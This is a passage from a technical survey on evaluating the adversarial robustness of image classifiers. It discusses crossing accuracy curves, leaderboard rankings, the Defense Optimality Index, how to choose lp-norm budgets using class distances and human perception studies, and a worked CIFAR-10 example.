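Differences are often smaller still among methods that train a single ordinary network. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) compared six such methods on CIFAR-10, including E-AT, SAT and AVG. Their average accuracies across norm-limited attacks were all between 52.9% and 54.0%, and repeated runs of the same method typically varied by a few tenths of a percentage point.

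Architecture can matter more than the training method. The table shows Yan and colleagues' results for stochastic gradient descent, using the checkpoint with the best l-infinity accuracy.

| CIFAR-10 network | l-infinity training: l-infinity | l-infinity training: l1 | l-infinity training: all three | l1 and l-infinity training: all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 (convolutional) | 44.1% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 37.7% |
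| ViT-B (transformer) | 31.0% | 32.6% | 28.1% | 29.6% |
| ViT-L (transformer) | 34.3% | 35.0% | 30.3% | 32.5% |

Joint training was essential for the convolutional network but added only about 2 points for the transformers, which kept most of their l1 robustness without it. The transformers were not better overall, since their clean accuracy was only 65% to 70% and the convolutional network scored higher in the last column.

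A joint defence needs to be tested in every norm it is supposed to cover. In one run, Yan and colleagues trained a larger convolutional network on l1 and l-infinity perturbations with Muon, a newer rule for updating weights. Between the best checkpoint and the last, the network's l1 accuracy fell from 47.7% to 11.1%, while its l-infinity accuracy fell by only 2 points and its l2 accuracy rose slightly. Testing only in those two norms would not have revealed the collapse in l1 accuracy.

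Most papers use "union" for the share of images classified correctly under every attack, but *Generalist++* (2025) defines it as the average of l-infinity and l2 accuracy. The two definitions can give very different numbers. For the l-infinity-trained ResNet-18 of Croce and Hein, accuracy averages 38.0% over the three norms, but only 6.3% of images are classified correctly under all three.

RobustBench ranks more than 120 models, separately for l-infinity and l2, and the best single-norm accuracies are far above the best joint ones. On CIFAR-10, the strongest l-infinity model that Scionis and colleagues tested kept 67.9% accuracy, and the strongest l2 model that Croce and Hein tested kept 81.7%. Croce and Hein's highest joint accuracy was 51.2%, after three epochs of E-AT on the large l-infinity-trained network. This training lowered the network's l-infinity accuracy from 65.6% to 54.3% but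 raised its l2 accuracy from 66.9% to 78.2% and its l1 accuracy from 8.1% to 58.3%.

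## When curves cross: rankings at one budget

A leaderboard that tests every model at one budget compares their accuracy curves at a single point. The choice of budget can change which of two models ranks higher if their curves cross, but not if one curve lies above the other at every budget.

Risse and colleagues illustrate this with two classifiers that separate the same data perfectly. One has a smooth boundary that runs close to half the points and far from the rest. The other has a winding boundary that keeps a moderate distance from all of them. At some budget ε, the winding classifier has 100% robust accuracy and the smooth one has 50%. At 2ε, the winding classifier falls to 0%, while the smooth one stays at 50%.

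They also proved that two curves can cross any number of times. For any two finite sets of budgets that don't overlap, there is a data distribution and a pair of classifiers such that one classifier is more accurate at every budget in the first set and the other is more accurate at every budget in the second. The proof uses inputs that are single numbers, for which the l-infinity and l2 norms are the same.

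Suppose classifier A should lead at budgets of 0.01 and 0.03, and classifier B at 0.02 and 0.04. A switches from label 0 to label 1 at an input value of 0.45, and B switches at 0.55. The data are ten inputs that both classifiers label correctly:

- Four inputs with label 0 lie just below A's boundary, two at a distance of 0.015 and two at 0.035.
- Three inputs with label 1 lie just above B's boundary, one at a distance of 0.005 and two at 0.025.
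- Three inputs lie far from both boundaries.

| Budget | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 90% |
| 0.02 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.03 | 80% | 70% |
| 0.04 | 60% | 70% |

Each boundary has its own group of inputs nearby, so moving one group changes one curve without changing the other. Covering more budgets only requires more inputs at suitable distances. But the theorem relies on choosing the data as well as the classifiers, so we can't infer from it how often the curves of real models cross.

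### Crossings between trained models

Real curves often cross because adversarial training lowers accuracy on unperturbed images but slows its fall as perturbations grow. MadryLab released CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture and different l2 training budgets as part of its *robustness* library (2019). The table gives their accuracy under 100 steps of PGD.

| l2 test budget | Ordinary training | Trained at 0.25 | Trained at 0.5 | Trained at 1.0 |
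|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 92.8% | 90.8% | 81.6% |
| 0.25 | 7.3% | 81.2% | 82.3% | 75.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 62.1% | 70.1% | 68.6% |
| 1.0 | 0.0% | 20.7% | 40.2% | 52.6% |
| 2.0 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 5.0% | 18.1% |

At the usual budget of 0.5, the networks trained at 0.5 and 1.0 are almost equally accurate. But the one trained at 1.0 is 9 points less accurate on unaltered images and 12 points more accurate at a budget of 1.0. The network trained at 0.25 is not the most accurate at any of these budgets, including 0.25.

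The library's ImageNet networks trained at l-infinity budgets of 4/255 and 8/255 are even closer when tested at the customary 4/255, with accuracies of 33.4% and 33.0%. The network trained at 4/255 has the higher clean accuracy, 62.4% against 47.9%, but the one trained at 8/255 leads when both are tested at 8/255, with 19.5% against 12.7%.

Different training methods can produce larger reversals. Risse and colleagues attacked five small CIFAR-10 networks with PGD in l-infinity. One was trained with Wong and Kolter's provable method, which minimises a guaranteed upper bound on the loss within the budget. Two others used maximum margin regularisation (MMR), which pushes decision boundaries away from the training images. One combined MMR with adversarial training, and the other, MMR-UNIV, applied it in l1 and l-infinity together.

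| l-infinity budget | Ordinary | Adversarial training | Wong and Kolter | MMR with adversarial training | MMR-UNIV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 40% | 62% | 57% | 58% | 46% |
| 4/255 | 1% | 32% | 43% | 37% | 26% |
| 8/255 | 0% | 8% | 27% | 16% | 9% |

Adversarial training goes from first among the four defences to last. It is last by only one point, but it trails Wong and Kolter's method by 19 points. Linear interpolation puts the crossing between those two at about 2/255, a common test budget. The exact crossing point is uncertain because PGD may have been less effective on some of these networks than on others.

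Dong and colleagues found that the CIFAR-10 accuracy curves of two networks cross at least twice. One is the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, and the other was trained with TRADES, a variant that penalises differences between a network's outputs on original and attacked images. TRADES has lower clean accuracy, 84.9% compared with 87.3%, but leads by 56.8% to 48.3% at 8/255 under an attack that takes repeated gradient steps. It still leads at 0.05 but is behind at 0.15. Since 0.15 is nearly five times the usual budget of 8/255, the second crossing matters only for very large perturbations.

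### A change of slope at the training budget

A curve can also bend near the budget used in training. For networks trained with MMR and adversarial attacks at an l-infinity budget of 0.1, Risse and colleagues saw the slope change at about 0.1 on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They did not report such a bend for networks trained by the same method on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 or on traffic signs at 4/255.

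The slope of an accuracy curve at a given budget depends on how many images have minimal distances near that budget. If a network trained at a budget of 0.1 has a curve that is shallow up to 0.1 and steep just beyond it, many images are misclassified under perturbations only slightly larger than those used in training. Adversarial training does little to prevent this, because once the network classifies an image correctly under every permitted perturbation, moving the decision boundary further away reduces the loss only slightly. The network can therefore score well at the commonly reported budget but fail on larger perturbations that people would find no more confusing.

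Risse and colleagues say the bend may be a sign of overfitting to the budget. The data may also contribute. MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images have large black areas, and threshold filters explain why the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues lost most of its accuracy between budgets of 0.3 and 0.35. Thresholds are less useful for colour photographs. MadryLab's CIFAR-10 networks also show no sharp drop in accuracy under l2 perturbations. The network trained at 0.5 loses 12 points between budgets of 0.25 and 0.5, then about 15 points for each further 0.25 up to 1.0.

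### Rankings in the other norm

A ranking in one norm may not hold in the other. Risse and colleagues compared MMR-UNIV with a network trained with MMR and adversarial attacks at an l2 budget of 0.1. The l2-trained network was more accurate at an l-infinity budget of 2/255, but MMR-UNIV was more accurate at an l2 budget of 0.1. The two sets of curves looked much alike overall, but each contained several crossings, so comparing the networks at one budget in each norm gave conflicting rankings.

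In the same comparison, the version of MMR with l-infinity training at 2/255 beat the l2-trained version in both norms, probably because the l2-trained network was trained against a much weaker attack. An l2 budget of 0.1 does far less damage to an undefended CIFAR-10 network than an l-infinity budget of 2/255.

The shape of a curve can also depend on the norm. Göpfert and colleagues give an example with two input values and the parabola x₂ = x₁² as the decision boundary. Every input lies at an l2 distance of exactly 1 from the parabola, so the l2 curve falls from 100% to 0% in one step. The l-infinity distance varies with the direction of the boundary. It is 1 below the parabola's lowest point, where the boundary is horizontal, but only about 0.71 beside a stretch that rises at 45 degrees, because an attacker can change both values by that amount at once. The l-infinity curve therefore falls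 gradually, and another classifier's l-infinity curve could cross it even if the two classifiers' l2 curves do not cross.

### How far rankings move

To measure how much crossings affect a real leaderboard, Scionis and colleagues ranked their 20 CIFAR-10 and ten ImageNet defences by accuracy under AutoAttack at ten budgets in each norm. In l2, 17 of the CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places over the tested range. In l-infinity, all ten ImageNet defences moved at least two places.

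Rankings can exaggerate small differences in accuracy. At the customary l2 budget of 0.5, seven of the CIFAR-10 models have accuracies between 62.2% and 66.7%, so a model could move six places by gaining less than five points. AutoAttack's errors in l2 also differ between models, which can change the order of models with similar accuracy. The tested range includes budgets far from the customary ones, and the ranking mostly reflects clean accuracy at very small budgets and depends on the few images that models still classify correctly at very large ones.

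Scionis and colleagues plot only two pairs that swap places beyond the customary budget:

| Pair | Accuracy at the customary budget | Leader at larger budgets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l2: Wang and Maini | 70.3% and 58.9% | Maini |
| ImageNet, l-infinity: Rodriguez-Munoz and Chen | 54.1% and 45.3% | Chen |

These two reversals are large, but the areas under the curves give a better idea of how common such reversals are. At an l2 budget of 0.5, 13 of the CIFAR-10 models are more accurate than the l1-trained Jiang model, yet 11 of those have a smaller area under their curves. So each of those 11 curves must fall below Jiang's at some other budget, most likely a larger one.

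Ranking by area under the curve instead of by accuracy at the customary budget rarely moves a model far. In l2 on CIFAR-10, it moves Jiang from 14th to third and Maini from 15th to seventh, but in l-infinity no model moves more than two places. On ImageNet, no model moves more than three places in l-infinity or one in l2. The choice of budget therefore matters most when a ranking mixes models trained in different norms, as the CIFAR-10 pool does, and much less when all the models were trained for the norm being tested.

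### The Defense Optimality Index

Scionis and colleagues propose ranking models by their whole curves, using a score they call the Defense Optimality Index. For each test image, they find the model in the pool with the largest minimal distance. These largest distances give a curve for an imaginary model that is as robust on every image as the best real one, which they call the defence frontier. A model's score is then

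DOI = (area under the model's curve) ÷ (area under the defence frontier)

Both areas run from a budget of zero to the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. A score of 100% means that no other model in the pool does better on any image.

The area under an accuracy curve equals the average minimal distance, with misclassified images counted as zero, so the index ranks models by average distance. Carlini and colleagues had already recommended the mean or median distance as the most useful single number for attacks without a fixed budget.

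A model's rank can differ greatly from one norm to another. The Gowal model with 66.7% accuracy at 8/255 ranks first among the CIFAR-10 models in l-infinity, with a score of 87.7%, but 16th of 20 in l2, with 54.2%, and 14th in l1. The scores are steady when the attack gets more computation, and in six of the eight combinations of dataset and norm, including l0 (a count of changed values), the order was the same at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image.

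The index removes the need to choose a budget, but it gives extra weight to images with very large distances. Suppose model A has a distance of 0.6 on all ten test images, while model B has 0.2 on seven images and 2.0 on three:

| | Model A | Model B | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at a budget of 0.5 | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Median distance | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Average distance | 0.60 | 0.74 | 1.02 |
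| Defense Optimality Index | 59% | 73% | 100% |

B has the larger area because of three images, even though A is far more accurate at 0.5. The area also includes perturbations large enough that they could change the true label. A would rank higher by the median, which does not depend on how far the most resistant images are from the boundary.

The scores also depend on the pool. Adding a model that raised the frontier's average distance to 1.5 would lower A's score to 40% and B's to 49%. Their order would stay the same, because the index divides every model's area by the same number. Scionis and colleagues have released a fixed reference pool so that scores remain comparable.

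*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) criticises ranking smoothed classifiers by the average l2 radius within which their predictions provably stay the same. It proves that a classifier that always gives the same label can have an arbitrarily large average, given enough noisy copies of each image. The Defense Optimality Index has the same problem. A classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image "frog" keeps 10% accuracy at any budget, so the frontier would never reach zero and the index would be undefined.

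Sun and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks while discarding difficult images. At a noise level of 0.5, this and two other changes that favoured easy images raised the average radius from 0.562 to 0.760, the highest of any method they compared. Clean accuracy fell from 68.7% to 59.3%. Certified accuracy fell from 57.6% to 54.8% at a radius of 0.25 but rose from 23.7% to 38.9% at a radius of 1.0. Of the ten papers in their survey that claimed a new record, seven relied on the average radius without showing an improvement at every radius. Any average distance can rise while accuracy at small budgets falls, but part of the problem is specific to smoothing, where the radius grows very steeply as the votes approach unanimity.

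Clean accuracy also affects the area under the curve. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) argues that this makes the area an unfair way to compare models with different clean accuracies. The objection is more serious for measuring attacks than for ranking defences, because an image the model already misclassifies needs no perturbation. Still, a single score cannot distinguish a model that makes many ordinary mistakes from one that is easy to attack. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) avoids a similar problem by reporting the number of failures separately from their severity, meaning how small a perturbation causes them. MultiRobustBench, a public CIFAR-10 benchmark, tests nine types of attack at 20 strengths each and ranks models separately by average and worst-case robustness.

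A single area score also doesn't show where on the curve a model is strong, as Scionis and colleagues acknowledge. Their paper includes two pairs of models whose curves cross. In l2, the Wang and Maini models score 59.5% and 60.4%, although Wang is 11 points more accurate at a budget of 0.5. In l-infinity, the Rodriguez-Munoz and Chen models score 75.0% and 74.1%, although Rodriguez-Munoz is 9 points more accurate at 4/255. The scores within each pair are nearly equal, but the better choice depends on the perturbation size a user expects.

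## Choosing the norm and the budget for an evaluation

A budget is too large if the permitted changes can alter the correct answer. Beyond that point, robust accuracy counts a model as correct for keeping a label that no longer fits the image. With pixel values scaled to [0, 1], an l-infinity budget of 0.5 allows any image to be turned into uniform grey, so it is an outer limit for every dataset. The same grey image is within an l2 distance of 0.5√d of any image, where d is the number of pixel values, or 27.7 on CIFAR-10. These limits are far above the budgets in use, so a useful limit has to be derived from the images in the dataset.

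### Distances between classes

Risse and colleagues measured how far images are from the nearest image with a different label. The table gives the smallest such distance in samples of 10,000 images, and half that distance.

| Dataset | Smallest l-infinity distance | Half | Smallest l2 distance | Half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.88 | 0.44 | 3.03 | 1.52 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.36 | 0.18 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
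| Traffic signs | 0.07 | 0.035 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.27 | 0.135 | 3.61 | 1.81 |

An attacker can turn one image into another with a different label if the perturbation can be as large as the distance between them. Risse and colleagues take this as the point where every classifier must trade accuracy for robustness. But the trade-off can begin at half that distance, because an attacker can then turn either image into the one halfway between them, and no classifier can give that image both labels.

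On CIFAR-10, the closest pair of images with different labels conflicts at an l-infinity budget of 0.135 (about 34/255) or an l2 budget of 1.81. The traffic sign images have the same number of pixels, but their conflicts begin at about 9/255 in l-infinity and 0.45 in l2. An l2 budget of 0.5, which is customary on CIFAR-10, therefore makes perfect robustness impossible on the traffic signs, and an l-infinity budget of 8/255 is just below the limit.

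A single conflicting pair forces a classifier to fail on only one image in 10,000, so accuracy need not drop sharply at these budgets. The budgets at which every image has a conflict are much larger. Even the most isolated CIFAR-10 image in the sample had an image of another class within 0.70 in l-infinity, and the corresponding distance in l2 was 18.57. At half these distances, 0.35 and 9.3, every image conflicts with at least one other.

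Class distances can also be used to compare budgets across norms. On CIFAR-10, 8/255 is 12% of the smallest l-infinity distance between classes, and 0.5 is 14% of the smallest l2 distance. The two customary budgets are nearly equivalent by this measure, although the largest perturbation allowed under the l-infinity budget is more than three times as long, in l2 norm, as the largest allowed under the l2 budget. The agreement may be accidental, since the closest pair in one norm may not be the closest in the other.

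These limits are probably too large. A larger sample would contain closer pairs, and an image can change class without matching any other image in the dataset.

### Changes that alter the digit

On MNIST, people start to see a different digit at perturbation sizes well below what the distances between classes would suggest. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for changes that alter the correct label while the model's answer stays the same. Their automatic method slightly shifts and rotates images of other digits, finds the one closest to the original, and uses it to alter the original within the budget. One of the researchers also edited digits by hand under the same limits.

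Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a label other than the original.

| l-infinity budget | Automatic changes that succeeded | Hand-made changes that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The customary l-infinity budget of 0.3 on MNIST is large enough to change the digit in about a quarter of cases. At 0.4, a person with an image editor can nearly always change it, even though this budget is still below the 0.44 at which the closest pair of digits conflicts.

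In these cases, robust accuracy counts the original label as correct and the label people would give as an error. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network proven to keep the original label on at least 87% of test images at a budget of 0.4. On 100 automatically generated examples, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the hand-made examples, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof is correct, but many of the original labels are wrong for the altered images.

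On the examples that had changed people's answers, an undefended network agreed with the new label more often than the defended models did. It agreed on 33% of them at 0.3 and 51% at 0.4. ABS with rounding agreed on none at 0.3 and 8% at 0.4, and the l-infinity-trained network of Mądry and colleagues agreed on none at 0.3. These percentages come from a small number of images, but larger training budgets also led to less agreement with people across a series of networks. Even networks trained at budgets below 0.1 did worse than the undefended one, so a cautious budget reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

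The same difficulty arises with photographs as well as digits. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with an l2 length of 19. Random noise of the same length left the goldfinch plainly visible. A classifier should change its label for the pineapple but not for the noise, yet an evaluation with an l2 budget of 19 counts any change of label as an error.

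A better distance measure could in principle separate the two cases, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that building a perfect one is as hard as the classification task. If a measure always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, a program could label any image correctly by copying the label of the nearest labelled image. An evaluator therefore has to work with an imperfect measure and find out how it fails.

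### Do the norms match what people see?

People can notice a change to an image and still classify it the same way, so perception studies have measured both noticeability and classification. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, measured noticeability. Participants saw a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and strengthened a change to it step by step until they could just see a difference. The study used ten kinds of change, two of them from attacks on a neural network. The analysis covers the 42 participants who passed the attention checks.

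If a norm matched perception, all the just-noticeable changes to one photograph would have the same size in that norm. They did not:

| Norm | Photograph | Change | Median size when just noticeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | Macaw | PGD perturbation | 4.1 |
| l2 | Macaw | Every value moved by the same amount | 17.3 |
| l-infinity | Cat | Small rectangle of 96 pixels | 35/255 |
| l-infinity | Cat | Square of 101 by 101 pixels | 12/255 |

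Another comparison shows that no lp norm reliably measures how noticeable a change is to people. Participants saw a picture with 288 red values changed by equal amounts, either scattered across it or gathered around the cat's eyes. Every lp norm gives these two changes the same size, but people noticed the change around the eyes at a median of 37/255 and the scattered change only at 62/255.

Sen and colleagues found that the l3 norm, which lies between l2 and l-infinity, came closest to people's judgements, though it still varied considerably. They used three photographs, which is enough to refute a general claim about norms but too few to establish which norm is best, so the result is a weak reason to prefer either l2 or l-infinity.

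Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, asked three groups of people to name the object in CIFAR-10 images. One group saw the originals. The other two saw attacked images that fooled the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. The perturbations were the same size for both of these groups, but the attack kept one group's images as structurally similar to the originals as possible and made the other group's images dissimilar. The similarity measure compares brightness, contrast and local patterns.

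| Images shown | Human accuracy, l2 size 6 | Human accuracy, l-infinity size 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 93% | 91% |
| Attacked but kept similar | 89% | 79% |
| Attacked and made dissimilar | 57% | 36% |

At a fixed size, the choice of perturbation changed human accuracy by 32 points in l2 and 43 points in l-infinity. The experiment shows that an l-infinity budget of 0.1 is too large, even though the closest pair of CIFAR-10 images conflicts only at 0.135. It leaves open whether the customary budgets of 0.5 in l2 and 8/255 in l-infinity are too large, because the sizes tested were 12 times and about three times as large, respectively.

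Large perturbations can also be harmless. Sharif and colleagues give two CIFAR-10 examples in which a slight shift or rotation leaves the photograph looking much the same but changes it by at least 15.8 in l2 and 0.87 in l-infinity. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) makes the same point and adds the opposite case, in which removing a few important edges greatly alters what people see but is a small change in any lp norm.

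Some researchers have therefore tried other measures. Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, collected human ratings of adversarial images and used them to test 15 measures of image fidelity that might replace the norms. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) limits the attacker using LPIPS, which measures the distance between the internal activations that two images produce in a neural network.

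Distances of this kind may exaggerate how visible an attack is. When Sen and colleagues compared activations in the last hidden layer of a network, just-noticeable PGD perturbations of the macaw had a median distance of 13.6, while just-noticeable changes to scattered red values had a median of 1.8. This is unsurprising, since attacks are designed to move a network's activations. LPIPS compares several layers and may do better, but it is safer to use it alongside human checks than in place of them.

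### People's answers at 8/255

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 network that kept 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at the customary l-infinity budget of 8/255. Three people and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the network misclassified.

The researchers called an image valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, or 28% of the network's failures and 7% of the test set. In 39% of the invalid images, most raters gave the same wrong answer as the network. Some of these images clearly showed the wrong object.

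The three people averaged about 64% on the attacked images. Assuming they would have correctly labelled every image the network got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%. Bartoldson and colleagues had separately estimated that network accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited computing power, based on how accuracy grew with model size and training data. They argue that the similarity between the two figures is evidence of a flaw in the benchmark, because part of the remaining error comes from images that no longer match their labels.

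The estimate is rough because all three raters were members of the research team and the rule for validity involves judgement. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and the raters made some mistakes on the originals, so a few of the 727 may have been unclear before the attack. In the other direction, the raters did not examine the 7,371 images that the network labelled correctly, some of which may also have changed class.

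Even so, a perturbation of 8/255 can change the correct label of some images. Excluding those images raises the network's accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%, a larger difference than the gap between many neighbouring models on a leaderboard. The problem may also grow as defences improve, since Bartoldson and colleagues cite evidence that attacks on robust networks mislead people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. They tested only l-infinity, so their figures cannot be used to set an l2 limit.

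### What limits a real attacker

So far the limit has come from the images, but an evaluator interested in security also has to consider what an attacker can do. Small norms are hard to justify on that basis. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, reviewed more than fifty papers on defences. Nearly all of the papers gave the attacker a randomly chosen image and allowed only changes with a small lp norm. Gilmer and colleagues then looked for real situations that fit these rules.

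| What the attacker must achieve | Example |
|---|---|
| Preserve the content of a given input | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Avoid looking suspicious | Wearing a disguise past a face recognition camera and human guards |
| Deliver content of a certain kind | Sending spam or malware |
| Nothing beyond the error itself | Unlocking a stolen phone |
| Make a change that nobody can detect | No convincing example found |

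People watching an illegal stream will tolerate cropping or an added border, which are very large changes in any norm. Spammers create their images from scratch, so there is no original to measure a distance from. The most common motivating example in the literature is a subtly altered stop sign that fools a self-driving car, but an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down.

An attacker may not need to change the input at all. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary images until the model gets one wrong. Adversarial training often makes this easier. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network has 87.3% clean accuracy, so an attacker would need about eight tries on average, compared with about 21 for the ordinary network, which has 95.2%.

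Gilmer and colleagues also attacked the l-infinity-trained MNIST network by altering only the background, without changing the digit or the pixels around it, and reduced its accuracy to 0%. Drawing random lines across the image also fooled the network, after a median of six attempts. These changes are large in every lp norm, but the digit remains legible, and many real attackers would need only that.

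One way to bring such concerns into an evaluation is to ask how often attacks must occur for a defence to be worthwhile. Suppose a share q of inputs are attacked within 8/255, and the undefended network fails on all of these. Adversarial training kept 45.8% accuracy under attack in the CIFAR-10 experiment, so the two networks are equally accurate overall when

95.2 (1 − q) = 87.3 (1 − q) + 45.8 q

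which gives q ≈ 15%. If fewer inputs are attacked, the undefended network makes fewer mistakes. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison of this kind in which one defence became preferable once attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally costly, and a mistake that an attacker chose may cost far more than an ordinary one.

Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagreed with part of its argument. He thought the number of errors usually matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily and repeat them. An undefended network might make few errors on ordinary images but still fail reliably after one predictable step along the gradient.

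### The case for norm limits

Carlini and colleagues accept that lp limits are a poor match for real threats, but they defend the tests because a precise limit makes a claim of robustness falsifiable. Passing such a test proves little about security, but they also argue that a model that fails against lp-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers.

This argument works when the realistic attacker can make every change that the norm limit allows. Someone who may submit any image that preserves the content can also submit one with a tiny perturbation, so a model that resists the broader attack must also resist the narrower one. The budget must be small enough to preserve the correct label, and an l-infinity budget of 0.4 on MNIST is too large. The attacker must also control the input values directly. A person who puts stickers on a road sign cannot set each pixel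 of the camera's image to within 1/255, so a model that fails under such fine changes might still withstand the stickers.

Carlini and colleagues give two other reasons to measure robustness, neither of which requires a realistic attacker. The first is to find rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but a deliberate search may find it quickly. The second is to measure how far machine perception still is from human perception.

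The choice of norm and budget depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A security test has to start from what the attacker can change. For a comparison with people, the budget must be small enough that people still give the original answer, and any images that confuse them should be removed. A study of how training works can use budgets that no attacker would face, if it reports each norm separately.

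### A worked example on CIFAR-10

A website might have to choose between two networks for sorting small uploaded photographs, such as the two ResNet-18 models by Rade that Scionis and colleagues tested, one trained against l-infinity attacks and the other against l2 attacks. People who upload files control every pixel, so the minimum-requirement argument applies. They have no reason to limit themselves to either norm, so the evaluator should test both. They can also crop and rotate their photographs, and Carlini and colleagues recommend testing such changes whenever a defence is meant to be general.

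The evaluator next sets the largest budgets at which to compare the two networks. Based on class distances, the limits are 34/255 in l-infinity and 1.8 in l2. The experiment by Sharif and colleagues lowers the l-infinity limit to below 25/255, and the results at 8/255 suggest that some labels are doubtful at budgets well below that. To choose the final limits, the evaluator can have several people who did not build the model label a sample of attacked images at a few budgets in each norm, and set each limit where their labels begin to differ from the original ones.

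Within those limits, the evaluator should report the whole curve of accuracy against perturbation budget in each norm, starting from clean accuracy. Two networks' curves can cross, so the choice of a single budget can determine which network looks more robust. The evaluator can compute the curve with a minimum-norm attack or with a binary search over budgets, which *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) uses.

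The attacks should continue past the limit until they succeed on every image, as Carlini and colleagues advise. This part of the curve is a check on the attack and should not be used to rank the networks.

It is tempting to save work by measuring l-infinity distances and multiplying by √d, about 55 for CIFAR-10. The average perturbations that Croce and Hein found with FAB for three other CIFAR-10 networks show how badly this works:

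| Training | Average l-infinity size | Multiplied by √d | Average l2 size as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.006 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| l-infinity adversarial | 0.024 | 1.33 | 0.73 |
| l2 adversarial | 0.019 | 1.05 | 0.70 |

The conversion overestimates the distance by about 50% for the l2-trained network and 80% for the l-infinity-trained one. It would therefore exaggerate both networks' robustness and the difference between them, since the measured l2 averages are nearly equal but the converted figures differ by more than a quarter.

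Each norm also needs its own attack. Carlini and colleagues suggest starting with PGD for l-infinity and the Carlini–Wagner attack for l2, then adapting both to the model. They warn against relying on a single gradient step or on the attack used in training. For the l-infinity-trained network in the table, DeepFool found average perturbations of 0.032 in l-infinity and 0.96 in l2, about a third too large in both norms. The newer combinations of minimum-norm attacks are a better starting point for l2, where AutoAttack's errors were largest.

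The Boundary Attack is worth adding in both norms, since it exposed an l2 weakness in the MNIST network that PGD had missed. The usual checks for a weak attack also apply, but Carlini and colleagues stress that no checklist is sufficient. If a model contains an unusual component, the evaluator has to work out how an attacker would get round it.

At the customary budgets, Scionis and colleagues found these accuracies for the two candidates:

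| Network | l-infinity, 8/255 | l2, 0.5 | Possible range when the attacker may use either norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity training | 57.4% | 65.3% | 22.7% to 57.4% |
| l2 training | 44.0% | 77.1% | 21.1% to 44.0% |

The average of the two accuracies is about 61% for both networks, so it barely helps to choose between them. But an attacker who can use either norm needs only one of the two attacks to succeed on each image. The last column gives the range of possible accuracies against this attacker, given the separate accuracies. Accuracy is highest if every image that survives the more damaging attack also survives the other, and lowest if the two attacks succeed on as few of the same images as possible.

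The ranges overlap, so the evaluator needs per-image results as well as the two totals. The true figures are probably near the top of their ranges, because in Croce and Hein's jointly trained networks, nearly every image classified correctly under the l-infinity attack was also classified correctly under the l2 attack. In that case, the l-infinity-trained network would lead by about 13 points.

This preference depends on the pair of budgets. With an l-infinity budget of 8/255 and an l2 budget of 0.5, the l-infinity attack lowers both networks' accuracy more than the l2 attack does, so it largely determines which network is preferred. With a smaller l-infinity budget or a larger l2 budget, the l2-trained network could do better. The website should calculate the worst case for several pairs of budgets within the limits that people's answers support, and choose the l-infinity-trained network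 only if it does better across the pairs that matter for the site's uploads.
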